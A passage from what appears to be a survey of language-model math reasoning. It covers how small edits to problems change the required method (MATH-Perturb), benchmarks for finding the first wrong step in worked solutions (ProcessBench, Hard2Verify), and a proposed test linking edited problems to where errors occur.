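The nearest counterpart to conditioning is how often a small edit to a problem changes the method needed to solve it. For example, two single-character edits to the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 have different effects: the usual factoring method still works if the 6 is changed to a 4, but not if the exponent is changed from 2 to 5.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made both kinds of edit to each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The original method still worked on one version of each problem but not on the other. Where it no longer worked, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both models from 2024. Some models applied the original method without checking whether it still worked. Their answers could then be right for a problem one small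 edit away, which is a small backward error with a large forward error.

The drop may also have occurred because the altered problems are harder. One edit of each kind also cannot show how sensitive a problem is, because sensitivity depends on the share of possible edits that change the method needed. A better test would make perhaps twenty small edits to each problem, record the share that require a new method, and check whether that share predicts failures on the original problems. It would have to compare problems of similar length and difficulty. If nearly every problem had small edits that require a new method, the measure would be as uninformative as sensitivity is for parity.

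### Finding the first wrong step

Predicting that a solver will fail on a problem is different from finding where its solution goes wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for the second task, *ProcessBench*, from 3,400 worked solutions, mostly to competition-level problems. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one, and a model had to find it. Networks trained to score individual steps did poorly on the harder problems. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better, and o1-mini outperformed GPT-4o.

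*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses harder material, taken from stronger models' solutions to recent, open-ended problems. Most open models were still worse than the commercial ones at judging the steps. Agarwal and colleagues automated the search for first errors, but only for matrix problems.

All of these methods need the solution as input, so they check for errors rather than predict them. A measure based on the problem alone can predict where an error will occur only if the solver follows a known procedure. For multi-digit addition, for example, the carry potential identifies the columns at risk. In Gaussian elimination, language models tended to go wrong when the first fractions appeared, and the matrix determines when that happens. But two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no steps in common, so the theorem alone is not enough to predict which step will fail.

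Edited problems may be a partial exception. If a solver tends to reuse the original method, its first error should come at the step that relied on the condition the edit changed. Anyone with the original solution could mark that step before the solver runs, then compare it with the first error that a human or a model finds in the solver's output.
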